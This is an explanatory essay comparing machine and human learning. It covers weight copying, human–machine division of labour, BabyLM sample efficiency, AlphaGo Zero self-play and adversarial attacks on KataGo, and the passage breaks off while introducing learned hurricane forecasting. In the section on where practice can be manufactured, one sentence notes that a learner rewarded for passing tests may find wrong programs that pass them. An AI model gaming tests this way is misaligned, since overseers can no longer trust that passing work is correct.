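# Where machine learners outdo human learners, and how people and machines divide the work

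## What machine learning is and why it could outdo human learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behaviour from data. A person writes a procedure that adjusts numbers, then runs it on examples until the numbers give good answers, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rules the computer follows. Machine learning programs now translate languages, forecast storms, read medical scans and drive cars. People still work alongside many of them, checking their output, taking the cases they handle badly or standing by to step in.

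A *machine learner* is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called its *weights*, to data instead of from hand-written rules. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, and since these are only numbers in a file, a computer can copy them exactly. This exact copying is much of the case for machine learners over human ones.

### Learning from examples

Take a taxi firm that wants to predict how many minutes a trip will last from its length in kilometres. The simplest learner for the job has one weight, w, and predicts w times the distance. Say w starts at 2 minutes per kilometre. The firm's records supply an example, a trip of 5 kilometres that lasted 15 minutes. The program predicts 10, which is 5 minutes too few, so w is too low and has to rise. How far? A standard rule, gradient descent, moves the weight by a small step in the direction that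 shrinks the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(wx - y)\,x$$

Here x is the distance, y is the true duration and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineer picks. With η at 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (10 − 15) × 5, or 2.25, and the prediction for the same trip rises from 10 to 11.25 minutes, closer to the true 15. A weight of 3 would fit this trip perfectly, but the next trip may be on an empty motorway, and a weight that changes to fit every new example exactly never settles. So the program takes thousands of small steps.

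A large language model learns through the same cycle of example, prediction, error and adjustment, but it has billions of weights instead of one. Its examples are stretches of text in which it predicts the next word, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight.

The idea goes back to at least the 1950s. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Arthur Samuel had been tuning a checkers program by hand since 1952, and by 1959 he had the computer do part of the tuning by adjusting numerical weights on more than thirty measures of how good a position was. Games also allow *self-play*, in which a program produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself, so nobody has to collect examples.

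Training is the period in which the weights change. Afterwards, when the program is used to make predictions, the weights normally stay fixed, so most deployed systems do not learn while they work. A chatbot can refer back to something a user typed ten minutes ago because that text is still part of its input, but the conversation does not change its weights. To improve a system, its makers collect new data, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. One reason for this caution is that further learning can make a program worse. Paul Scott points out in *Learning*, a paper from a 1983 conference on artificial intelligence, that Samuel's program got worse at beating strong opponents when Samuel let it go on learning against weak ones.

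*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People tend to need much less than large networks do. An *out-of-distribution case* is a situation unlike anything in the data a system was trained on. If all the firm's records come from dry weekdays, the taxi program will still return a figure for a trip in a blizzard, with no indication that the figure is worthless.

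### Why make machines learn at all?

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked his own field this question in a 1983 chapter titled "Why Should Machines Learn?". As Scott restates the argument, it starts from how bad human learning is. Passing expertise from one person to another is tedious and takes years, and the next person has to start again from nothing. The knowledge in a program, however, can simply be copied to any number of other machines. Learning then looks like a workaround for creatures that cannot copy knowledge, and there seems to be little reason to build it into a computer when a programmer could put the knowledge in directly.

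That was a reasonable question in 1983. The applied success of the day was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from a specialist's facts and rules of thumb. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in which Simon praised one such program, Caduceus, as good enough at diagnosis that a physician with a difficult case might want to consult it.

Scott's answer is that "just program it in" makes the job sound easier than it was. Building an expert system took at least two people, a specialist who had the expertise and an engineer who tried to turn it into rules, and the work was slow. Worse, specialists could not explain much of what they knew. A chess grandmaster, for example, cannot supply an algorithm that plays like a grandmaster. Simon's own research suggests how much such an algorithm would have to contain. In *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future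 Potential*, a lecture from the mid-1980s, Simon credits a grandmaster with at least 50,000 board patterns, each with some memory of what to do about it, which is far too many to extract by interview.

Scott observes that teaching a person takes much less effort than programming a machine, and that even a poor teacher gets most of the material across. Students do nearly all the work, practising on toy problems and building up concepts that the teacher could not have put into words. Otherwise, he argues, getting a machine to write programs would be no harder than teaching an introductory programming course. A machine that could learn this way would acquire the part of expertise that no one can write down. Scott grants that the knowledge must be formalisable in principle, or a machine could not hold it, but he claims that a person may find it extremely difficult, or impossible, to formalise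 it directly.

He also grants that learning from experience might take a machine as long as it takes a human, but the machine has to do it only once. After that, he writes, "One simply makes a copy (or a thousand copies)" of the finished expert. Copying doesn't replace learning, though, because only learning produces new knowledge.

Simon did not oppose machine learning, and Scott took the chapter as a deliberate provocation. In the talk that Staples reported, Simon said that whoever writes a learning program need not know what it will learn. He had helped write one himself, BACON, which searched tables of numbers for regularities and recovered Kepler's third law (a planet's period varies as the 3/2 power of its distance from the sun) in under a minute. He also made an exception to his argument for systems too complex to modify by hand in practice. That exception has since become the usual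 case. A network with billions of weights is such a system, and no one could set its weights directly even with perfect knowledge of the subject.

Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983), in *Machine Learning*, report that many other researchers had already turned to learning to get past the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the difficulty of encoding ever more knowledge by hand. Scott was right on the main point. Simon's observation about copying has also held up, though it is now used to support the opposite conclusion.

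### Copies that pool what they learn

Simon and Scott had in mind duplicating one finished expert many times. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, extends the idea to copies that share what they learn while they are still learning.

Hinton's argument, which he gave as a public lecture in May 2023 (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), compares two kinds of hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he calls the first kind mortal. This is a brain, or a low-power analogue computer that imitates one, and it learns by exploiting the quirks of its own material. What it learns is usable only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware dies. A younger system can acquire the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers, the second kind, need far more energy and very precise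 manufacture, but the same weights run on any suitable machine. Thousands of identical copies can therefore each study a different dataset and then average their weight changes.

Written out for n copies that all start from the same weights w, where Δᵢ is the change that copy i computes from its own data, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The taxi firm can do this with three copies of its program, all with w = 2 and η = 0.01. Each copy gets a different trip.

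| Copy | Trip | Prediction | Change the copy computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 km in 15 min | 10 min | +0.25 |
| B | 10 km in 24 min | 20 min | +0.40 |
| C | 5 km in 9 min | 10 min | −0.05 |

The changes add up to 0.60, so their average is 0.20, and the weight in all three copies moves to 2.20. Copy A never processed the trips that went to B and C, but those trips affected its weight as much as they affected the weights in B and C. *Analyzing the benefits of communication channels between deep learning models* (2019) describes the same exchange in large training runs, where each copy sends a noisy estimate of the right adjustment to a central system and gets back the combined estimate.

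Pooling lets the firm learn faster. Three copies that start from the same weight and take one step each end up, once pooled, with the same weight as a single program that averages over all three trips. A thousand copies can get through a thousand trips in roughly the time one copy needs for one, plus the time to exchange the results. Pooling does not improve sample efficiency, because finding a good weight still takes just as many trips. Hinton says that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because of this sharing. That is plausible as a claim about how much material they get through, but it leaves open how much they learn from each page.

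The common starting point also matters. In two networks trained from different starting points, the weight at a given position can have unrelated functions, and averaging them would usually produce a useless network. No two brains have the same wiring, so people can't combine what they have learned this way and have to use language instead.

Language carries far less information by comparison. In an interview clip on CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits. For text, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows 17 bits for each token, a word or piece of a word, and calls that conservative. At that rate a sentence of 25 tokens holds 425 bits, and a teacher who spoke one every five seconds without stopping would need more than 370 years to convey a trillion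 bits. The same work estimates the traffic for a group of 128 AI chips at 131 gigabytes per second of weight adjustments in training and 85 kilobytes per second of text in use, a ratio of about 1.5 million to one with no compression on either side. It proposes exploiting this gap by using connections with enough capacity to run a model but far too little to train one.

These ratios overstate the machines' advantage. Bits measure how much data is sent, and most of a trillion bits of weight changes encode tiny adjustments. A sentence can convey a lot because the listener already knows a great deal. "Don't touch the blue wire" is a few dozen characters long and changes what an apprentice does at once, without a thousand examples of people touching it. The 2019 study notes that people manage to exchange very rich concepts through words despite the small bandwidth, and takes this as a reason to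 develop a similar language for networks.

The pooling Hinton describes happens during training, and copies usually do not pool anything once they are in use. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice*, note that teams of language-model agents usually work together by sending one another text. They instead used the sender's internal activity to compute a temporary change to the receiver's weights. With three agents built on a small model, this method gained up to 8.5 points of accuracy over one agent alone. It also processed up to 83 per cent fewer tokens than a team that exchanged text, with competitive accuracy on four of five benchmarks. But each weight change lasts for only one query, so the receiver does not accumulate knowledge from one query to the next.

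### What comes from learning and what comes from being a machine

People who say that machines outdo human learners often have several advantages in mind, only some of which come from learning. Machine learning can process enormous volumes of data and keep the result in a form that can be copied exactly. Endurance and expendability are advantages of machines in general, including those that don't learn. A thermostat can run continuously without tiring, and a camera on a pole can go into a flooded tunnel that would kill a person.

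Learning widens the range of tasks to which those older advantages apply. A 1940s autopilot could hold a heading all night, but no machine then could read X-rays all night, because nobody could write the rules for reading them. Learning also makes the loss of a machine less serious in one respect, since its weights survive wherever someone has kept a copy. The hardware is still lost, along with any data the machine had not yet sent back.

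Exact copying has a drawback that Simon's argument leaves out. Human trainees make somewhat different mistakes, so colleagues can catch some of them, but every copy of a network has the same blind spots.

### The Fitts list

Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists already counted endurance as an advantage of machines in 1951, when they wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the American board in charge of developing air navigation. They considered which jobs in air traffic control should go to people and which to machines, and their answer became known as the Fitts list.

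| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Fast responses, and strong, smooth, precise force |
| Perceiving patterns in what they see and hear | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Long-term memory, with the relevant fact recalled when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
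| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues gave machines the routine work partly because machines do not become bored or inattentive. They warned that their list of what people do better might not last, since nobody could foresee what engineers would later build. Machine learning has since taken on abilities from that list, most clearly inductive reasoning. The group wrote that no one had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively, but a program that fits its weights to examples and then handles new ones is doing a form of induction. The list is therefore a poor guide to what machines can do today, though it is still right to ask who should do what in any particular job.

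### Ways to divide the work

The 1951 report describes four ways to divide the work between people and machines, from full automation to human controllers with better displays. Engineers now distinguish several arrangements between those two extremes, and a post office that uses software to read handwritten addresses could adopt any of them.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must decide or approve before the machine's output takes effect, as when a clerk confirms each address before the letter moves. A *human supervisor* watches a machine act by itself and can step in, like a clerk who stands by the belt with a stop button. *Deferral* is a rule by which the machine handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. The rule is usually a threshold, so the software sorts a letter itself if its confidence in the address is above some level, and otherwise sends the letter to the clerk.

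Deferral depends on whether the machine's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose the software keeps 9,000 letters out of 10,000 and misreads 1 per cent of those. The clerk gets the 1,000 letters on which the software had low confidence, but never sees the 90 that it misread with high confidence. Cases unlike the training data are the obvious danger, because a program can be as confident in a blizzard as on a dry weekday.

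*Augmentation* means that a human-machine team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* is harder to reach because the team has to do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. If the clerk reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly, the software 95 and the two together 93, the post office has augmentation without synergy. It would read more addresses correctly by using the software alone.

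A person in any of these positions can also get worse at the job. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence contradicts it, as when the clerk reads "Leeds" but accepts "Lewes" because the machine suggested it. *Vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one keeps watch. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that people no longer practice because they leave the work to a machine.

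Fitts and his colleagues worried about two of these before the terms were common. They warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert, and proposed that machines instead monitor people and block violations of basic safety rules. The foreword to their report predicted disagreement on this point and called for research to settle it.

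An *oversight gap* is a point where a person is supposed to catch a machine's errors but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to do so. The 1951 report contains an early description of one. The group wrote that a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs an adequate understanding of the traffic at that moment and just before it. A controller who starts paying attention when the alarm sounds has already missed some of the information needed to decide what to do.

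## How much data people and machines need to learn language and Go

People and machines both learn language and the board game Go. By a rough count, machines get far more practice at both than people do.

### Words heard and words read

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day, or some 19 million in their first four years. The amount varies widely between homes, and the psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the total by age 12 at 24 to 84 million words. A child who heard 13,000 words a day would reach 57 million by that age, near the middle of the range. Reading for an hour a day from age seven, at 200 words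 a minute, would add another 22 million by age 12.

For a recent machine, take the models in *DeepSeek V4*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is something like 24 trillion words. (The conversion is rough, since the text is not all English.) *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives 1 to 10 trillion words as the usual range for current models, so DeepSeek's figure is on the high side. At a child's rate of listening, getting through it would take

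$$\frac{24 \times 10^{12}\ \text{words}}{13{,}000 \times 365\ \text{words per year}} \approx 5.1\ \text{million years}$$

which is longer than the genus *Homo* has existed. An adult who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would still need about 183,000 years. Put the other way round, the model gets roughly 420,000 words for every word a twelve-year-old has heard.

Training on so much text gives a language model a wider range of knowledge than any person could get by studying. A child's 57 million words come mostly from one household and one school, in one or two languages. A model's trillions of words include tax law, organic chemistry, Portuguese football reports and old printer manuals, and the model can answer questions about any of them.

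But the volume of text suggests, if anything, that the machine learns inefficiently. The ratio of 420,000 to one exaggerates how slow it is, though, because much of that text teaches things no twelve-year-old knows. A fair comparison has to hold fixed either the amount of text or what is learned.

### Children speed up

Frank held the thing learned fixed, by looking at how vocabulary grows. His data were parents' reports of the words their children said, for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model every word has a difficulty and every child has an ability that rises with age. For a given child and word, the odds that the child says the word at age t follow

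$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

The exponent κ measures acceleration. If κ is 1, each month of listening adds as much evidence as the month before, and if κ is greater than 1, later months add more.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of children. Between 20 and 24 months, a child's age grows by a factor of 1.2. If κ were 1, the odds of the child saying a particular word would grow by the same factor, but with κ at 10.6 they grow almost sevenfold. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

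Frank then trained small GPT-2-type language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ was about 1, meaning that new text brought the same proportional return however much the models had already learned.

Children learn language faster as they grow because their memory and processing speed improve, and because they can use the language they know to work out more. For example, a child who understands "is eating" can tell from "the ibex is eating" that an ibex is probably an animal. Frank's study cannot separate these causes. It relies on how well a statistical model fits, and parents' reports don't distinguish how many words a child knows from how much the child talks.

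Large models can also learn a new word from a single example in a prompt, much as in the ibex example. But Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, far more language than a child hears. A comparison of sample efficiency therefore depends on whether it includes this earlier training.

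### BabyLM: training on a child's ration

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, limits how much text a model can learn from. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the "strict" track, or 10 million in "strict-small", and may choose the text themselves. Since 2025, the rules have also capped the total number of words a model can process in training, counting repeats, at 1 billion for strict and 100 million for strict-small. This allows ten passes through the standard datasets.

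Two of these rules favour the machines. A model may go through its training text ten times, whereas a child hears each conversation only once. Entrants may also use a second, larger model as a teacher. The text the teacher writes counts towards the limit, but the text it was trained on does not. A parent has also heard far more language than the child, but far less than a large model trained on text from the internet.

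The organisers score entries on several tests. BLiMP checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, entity tracking tests whether a model can follow objects as they move between boxes, and GLUE tests comprehension after some extra training. Other tests compare the model with people, for instance on which words slow readers down or the order in which children learn words.

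In 2025 the organisers entered earlier winners as baselines, and the newcomers had trouble beating them. These are the averages that Charpentier and colleagues report, with language tasks and likeness to humans weighted equally:

| 2025 track | Best new model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Strict-small (10 million words) | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Text with images | 19.9 | 31.1 |
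| Text with a teacher model | 37.6 | 37.3 |

Two models tied at 42.3 in strict-small. MoEP led only because of its similarity to humans, and scored below the best baselines on the language tasks. AMLM-Hard beat the baselines on both similarity to humans and the language tasks. It belongs to a family of models that concentrate their training on the words that are hardest for them to predict, which seems sensible when training data is limited.

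*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top strict-small score was 42.25 as of 8 September 2026. The 2026 average combines different tests with different weights, so this score is not comparable with the earlier one and is not evidence of a standstill. The winning model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments itself. Its closest outside rival scored 41.80.

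Scores on the individual tests are more informative than the total. Among ten leading models on that date, scores on everyday physical common sense ranged from 36.08 to 40.68, where guessing would give 37.5. After training on 10 million words, the best models in the competition had learned almost nothing about how objects behave. They did better on grammar, scoring between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50.

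Ten times as much text helps with grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the strict track was 80.75 per cent as of May 2026. World knowledge lags in that track too. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) report an EWoK score of 59.54, the highest of any strict entry at the time, on a test where guessing gives 50.

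The challenge compares models with children less directly than its name suggests, because most of its tests have no scores from children. Charpentier and colleagues found that some 2025 models matched Llama 70B, a far larger model, on BLiMP, but all of them fell short of human scores on GLUE. They also gave an award to a study by Askari and colleagues that does compare models with children. It tested conversational maxims, such as being relevant and saying no more than one needs to, and models trained on 100 million words fell well short of the children.

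The pattern holds with real children's input. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of video recordings from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. Some of the apparent learning at this scale is shallow. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* finds that models adapt to the language of the particular child they learn from, and that a program counting only five-word sequences reproduces much of this pattern. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first BabyLM round that a human-scale dataset is enough for models to learn robust linguistic generalisations, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a human mind. That seems right for grammar, but the gap in world knowledge is still wide.

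### What children have besides words

One objection is that the word count leaves out most of a child's experience. A child who hears "cup" can usually see one, pick it up, drop it and watch a parent react. A child is also born with a brain that evolution has shaped. Perhaps children have more data of other kinds and are no more efficient than machines.

Sight is the easiest of these to add, but so far it has helped little in BabyLM. No entry in the image track beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, and in 2026 Choshen and colleagues merged that track into the text tracks, partly for lack of entrants. These results are weak evidence that sight doesn't help, because the images were captioned pictures, quite unlike what a toddler sees. Charpentier and colleagues also accept that the image features they supplied may have held entrants back.

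Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more natural test in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the words spoken nearby. When asked to match a word to one of four pictures, the network was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A small sample of one child's experience is therefore enough for a network to connect some nouns to objects, but this does not show that sight closes the gap in grammar or common sense. Meta's *Leaderboard* now ranks models on a broader set of such tests, including matching whole sentences as well as nouns and adjectives, and has baselines trained on children's video.

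BabyLM has also tried social feedback, with a larger model playing the adult. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) describes the winner of the 2025 interaction track, which wrote story continuations that a Llama model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner averaged 37.6, barely above the baseline with a teacher and well below the best text-only baseline. Another entry states its conclusion in its title, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025). But none of these experiments reproduces what a parent does. When a child points at a biscuit and says "bibi", the adult works out what the child wants and supplies the word at the moment the child cares about it.

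Action has been tested least. BabyLM has never had a track in which the learner can move anything, so the competition hasn't tested the idea that children learn "heavy" by lifting things.

The remaining possibility is evolved structure, and the classic argument for it comes from how children form questions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front to get "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The simpler rule of moving the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children almost never make this mistake, although they rarely hear the sentences that would show the simpler rule is wrong. The linguists who make this argument say that children are born expecting grammar to depend on the structure of a sentence instead of on the order of its words.

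*How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested this with networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children. The networks preferred the kind of error that children avoid. This supports the argument, but 8.5 million words is slightly below the low end of what an American child hears by age three, and more text might have corrected the networks. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) built training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words so researchers can check this and similar cases at several stages of childhood.

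Building structure into a network also helps somewhat, but it is not enough on its own. Brasoveanu and colleagues gave their networks a channel for relations between words, separate from the words themselves. The idea came from seven-month-old infants, who can recognise a pattern such as ABA in syllables they have never heard. When trained on 10 million words, the modified networks beat matched standard ones on BLiMP, most clearly on sentence structure. Their best 100-million-word model came sixth out of 55 overall.

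Evolution can replace only some of the language data a child would otherwise need. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes for the entire body, so it cannot contain a library's worth of text. It could contain a preference for certain kinds of rule, and a good preference can spare a learner a very large number of examples.

### How AlphaGo Zero made its own games

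The supply of human text is finite, but a machine can produce as much Go practice as its computing time allows. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are far too many possible games to search them all, so both people and programs need to judge which moves deserve attention.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and a network with random weights, and trained it by repeated self-play.

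1. The network takes in a board position. It outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. At first both are nonsense.
2. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and uses p and v to decide which lines to explore. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. Because π draws on looking ahead, it is usually better than p.
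3. The program picks a move on the basis of π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1 for each position, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v towards z.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the production of games.

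The quantity that step 4 reduces is

$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where a runs over the possible moves and the last term discourages very large weights. Suppose there are three moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search arrives at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The network forecasts v = 0.1 and the player goes on to win, so z = 1. The first term is 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and the second is 1.14. To lower them, training raises the forecast and shifts probability to the second move. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can look further along the good lines. Its answer improves, and the network then has a better target to learn from.

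The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours, and at the end of the run it beat that version by 100 games to nil. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The version it trained beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

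A person who played eight one-hour games a day, with no days off, would play 2,920 games a year. At that rate, it would take about 1,700 years to play as many games as the three-day run and about 9,900 years to match the 40-day run. If Lee had kept up this impossible schedule from the age of 5 until he met AlphaGo at 33, he would have played around 82,000 games, a sixtieth of the number in the shorter run. These comparisons leave out the 1,600 simulations behind every move.

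Measured by games played, Lee was a far more efficient learner than AlphaGo Zero. He could also study with teachers and draw on centuries of Go theory, which the program could not, but it didn't need to be efficient because it could play millions of games in days. It also learned some things in an unusual order. Beginners learn the "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, in their first lessons, but Silver and colleagues report with some surprise that AlphaGo Zero learned it only much later in training.

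### Where practice can be manufactured

Self-play works in Go because the rules and results are exact. A simulated game of Go is a real game, so inaccurate physics in the simulator can't stop what is learned from carrying over. Every finished game is also labelled correctly and automatically. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, which avoids the trouble Samuel had when his checkers program practised against weak players.

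Chess and the Japanese game shogi meet the same conditions. AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. Mathematics partly meets them, since software can check every step of a formal proof, and a program can attempt millions of proofs and learn from those that pass. Programming comes close when there are good tests, but a wrong program can still pass them, and a learner rewarded for passing may find such programs.

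Most real-world tasks do not meet the conditions that let a machine learn Go by playing itself. No rule decides who has won a conversation, and a simulated patient responds to treatment as a real one would only if the simulator's theory of the disease is right. A weather model has similar trouble with storms missing from its training data, because more computing time does not produce observations of real storms. Even a language model trained on as much language as a child hears cannot learn to speak well just by talking to a copy of itself, because if neither copy knows what an ibex is, neither can teach the other.

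### Millions of games and a blind spot

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. If a game lasts 200 moves, the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run contained about 6 billion positions, or roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ of the total. Any program therefore has to generalise from the positions in its training games, and self-play produces only those that players like itself tend to reach.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to find positions that KataGo handles badly. KataGo is a free Go program that learned largely through self-play and is stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was not good at Go and lost easily to human amateurs. It won by steering play towards a rare arrangement in which a ring of KataGo's stones is in danger of capture.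 KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, so the weakness seems to come from something these programs share, not just from one set of weights. Anyone who learns the method can use it against every copy of a vulnerable program.

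The mistake is surprisingly basic. A competent amateur who saw the position would count the free points around the ring and notice the danger. KataGo had not learned to do this in many millions of games, presumably because those games so rarely required it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that fix and two others, and trained a new attacker against each (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024).

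| Repair | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built examples of the problem positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the repairs stopped the original attack, but none held up against an attacker that had time to look for a new one. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old ring. This bears on sample efficiency because a person who had lost a game this way would probably be wary of every such ring afterwards, whatever its size or place on the board. The programs learned the examples they got but learned the general point much less well.

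KataGo still beats anyone who plays normally, so its weakness against these unnatural opponents hardly matters to a player who wants a sparring partner. Such weaknesses do matter where someone has a reason to look for them, or where strange cases arise naturally. Go's exact rules and unlimited practice make it a favourable setting for repairing them, yet the repairs still failed.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

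In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can get at what a machine has learned from extensive chess practice. AlphaZero cannot explain its moves in words, so the researchers had to find the concepts it had learned inside the network.

They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with its activity along a worse line it had considered. A pattern that reliably separates the two is a candidate concept. Many candidates were already known to chess players or meant nothing outside one position, so the team filtered them twice. First, they kept only concepts that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Then they gave examples of each remaining concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only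 if that version chose better moves in new positions where the concept applied.

Four leading grandmasters then worked through a few dozen puzzles built on the surviving concepts. They tried some on their own, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the last set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

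The study had four players and no control group, so its evidence is suggestive at best. The smallest gain was about one extra puzzle, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the style of puzzle. Still, the players had very few examples to learn from, whereas AlphaZero had needed 44 million games. If the players did learn from so few, it was because they already had the huge store of patterns that Simon described and could quickly place a new idea among them, much as the preschooler does with the ibex.

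Go professionals have been studying with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs arrived. Players also began to depart more often from earlier play. The timing makes it likely that the programs caused these changes, though a historical record cannot prove it.

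## Hurricane forecasting with a learned model and expert forecasters

In 2025 and again in 2026, a model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather predicted hurricane paths better than the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) at most lead times. It did so even though the most destructive hurricanes are rare, which left it few examples to learn from. NHC's forecasters could look at the model's output before issuing their own forecasts.

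Hurricanes are tropical cyclones, rotating storms that draw their energy from warm seas, with sustained winds of at least 64 knots (74 mph). They are rated by wind speed from Category 1, the weakest, to Category 5, which starts at 137 knots (157 mph). A forecast mainly covers the storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its maximum sustained wind).

### Two ways to compute a forecast

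A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points on a three-dimensional grid. It uses the equations for air motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each value will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values, thousands of times if necessary, until it reaches the day it is forecasting.

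Fine grids require a lot of computation. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows about eightfold. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on DeepMind's model, describes the resulting dilemma for hurricane forecasters. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so predicting its track requires a model that covers a very large area. Intensity seems to depend heavily on small-scale processes around the core, which only a fine grid can capture. No agency has the computing power to run a fine grid over the whole globe, so forecasters have relied on coarse global models for track and fine local ones for intensity.

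A learned weather model replaces the equations with a trained network. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, M is the network and θ its weights, one pass computes

$$x(t + 6\ \text{hours}) = M(x(t),\, \theta)$$

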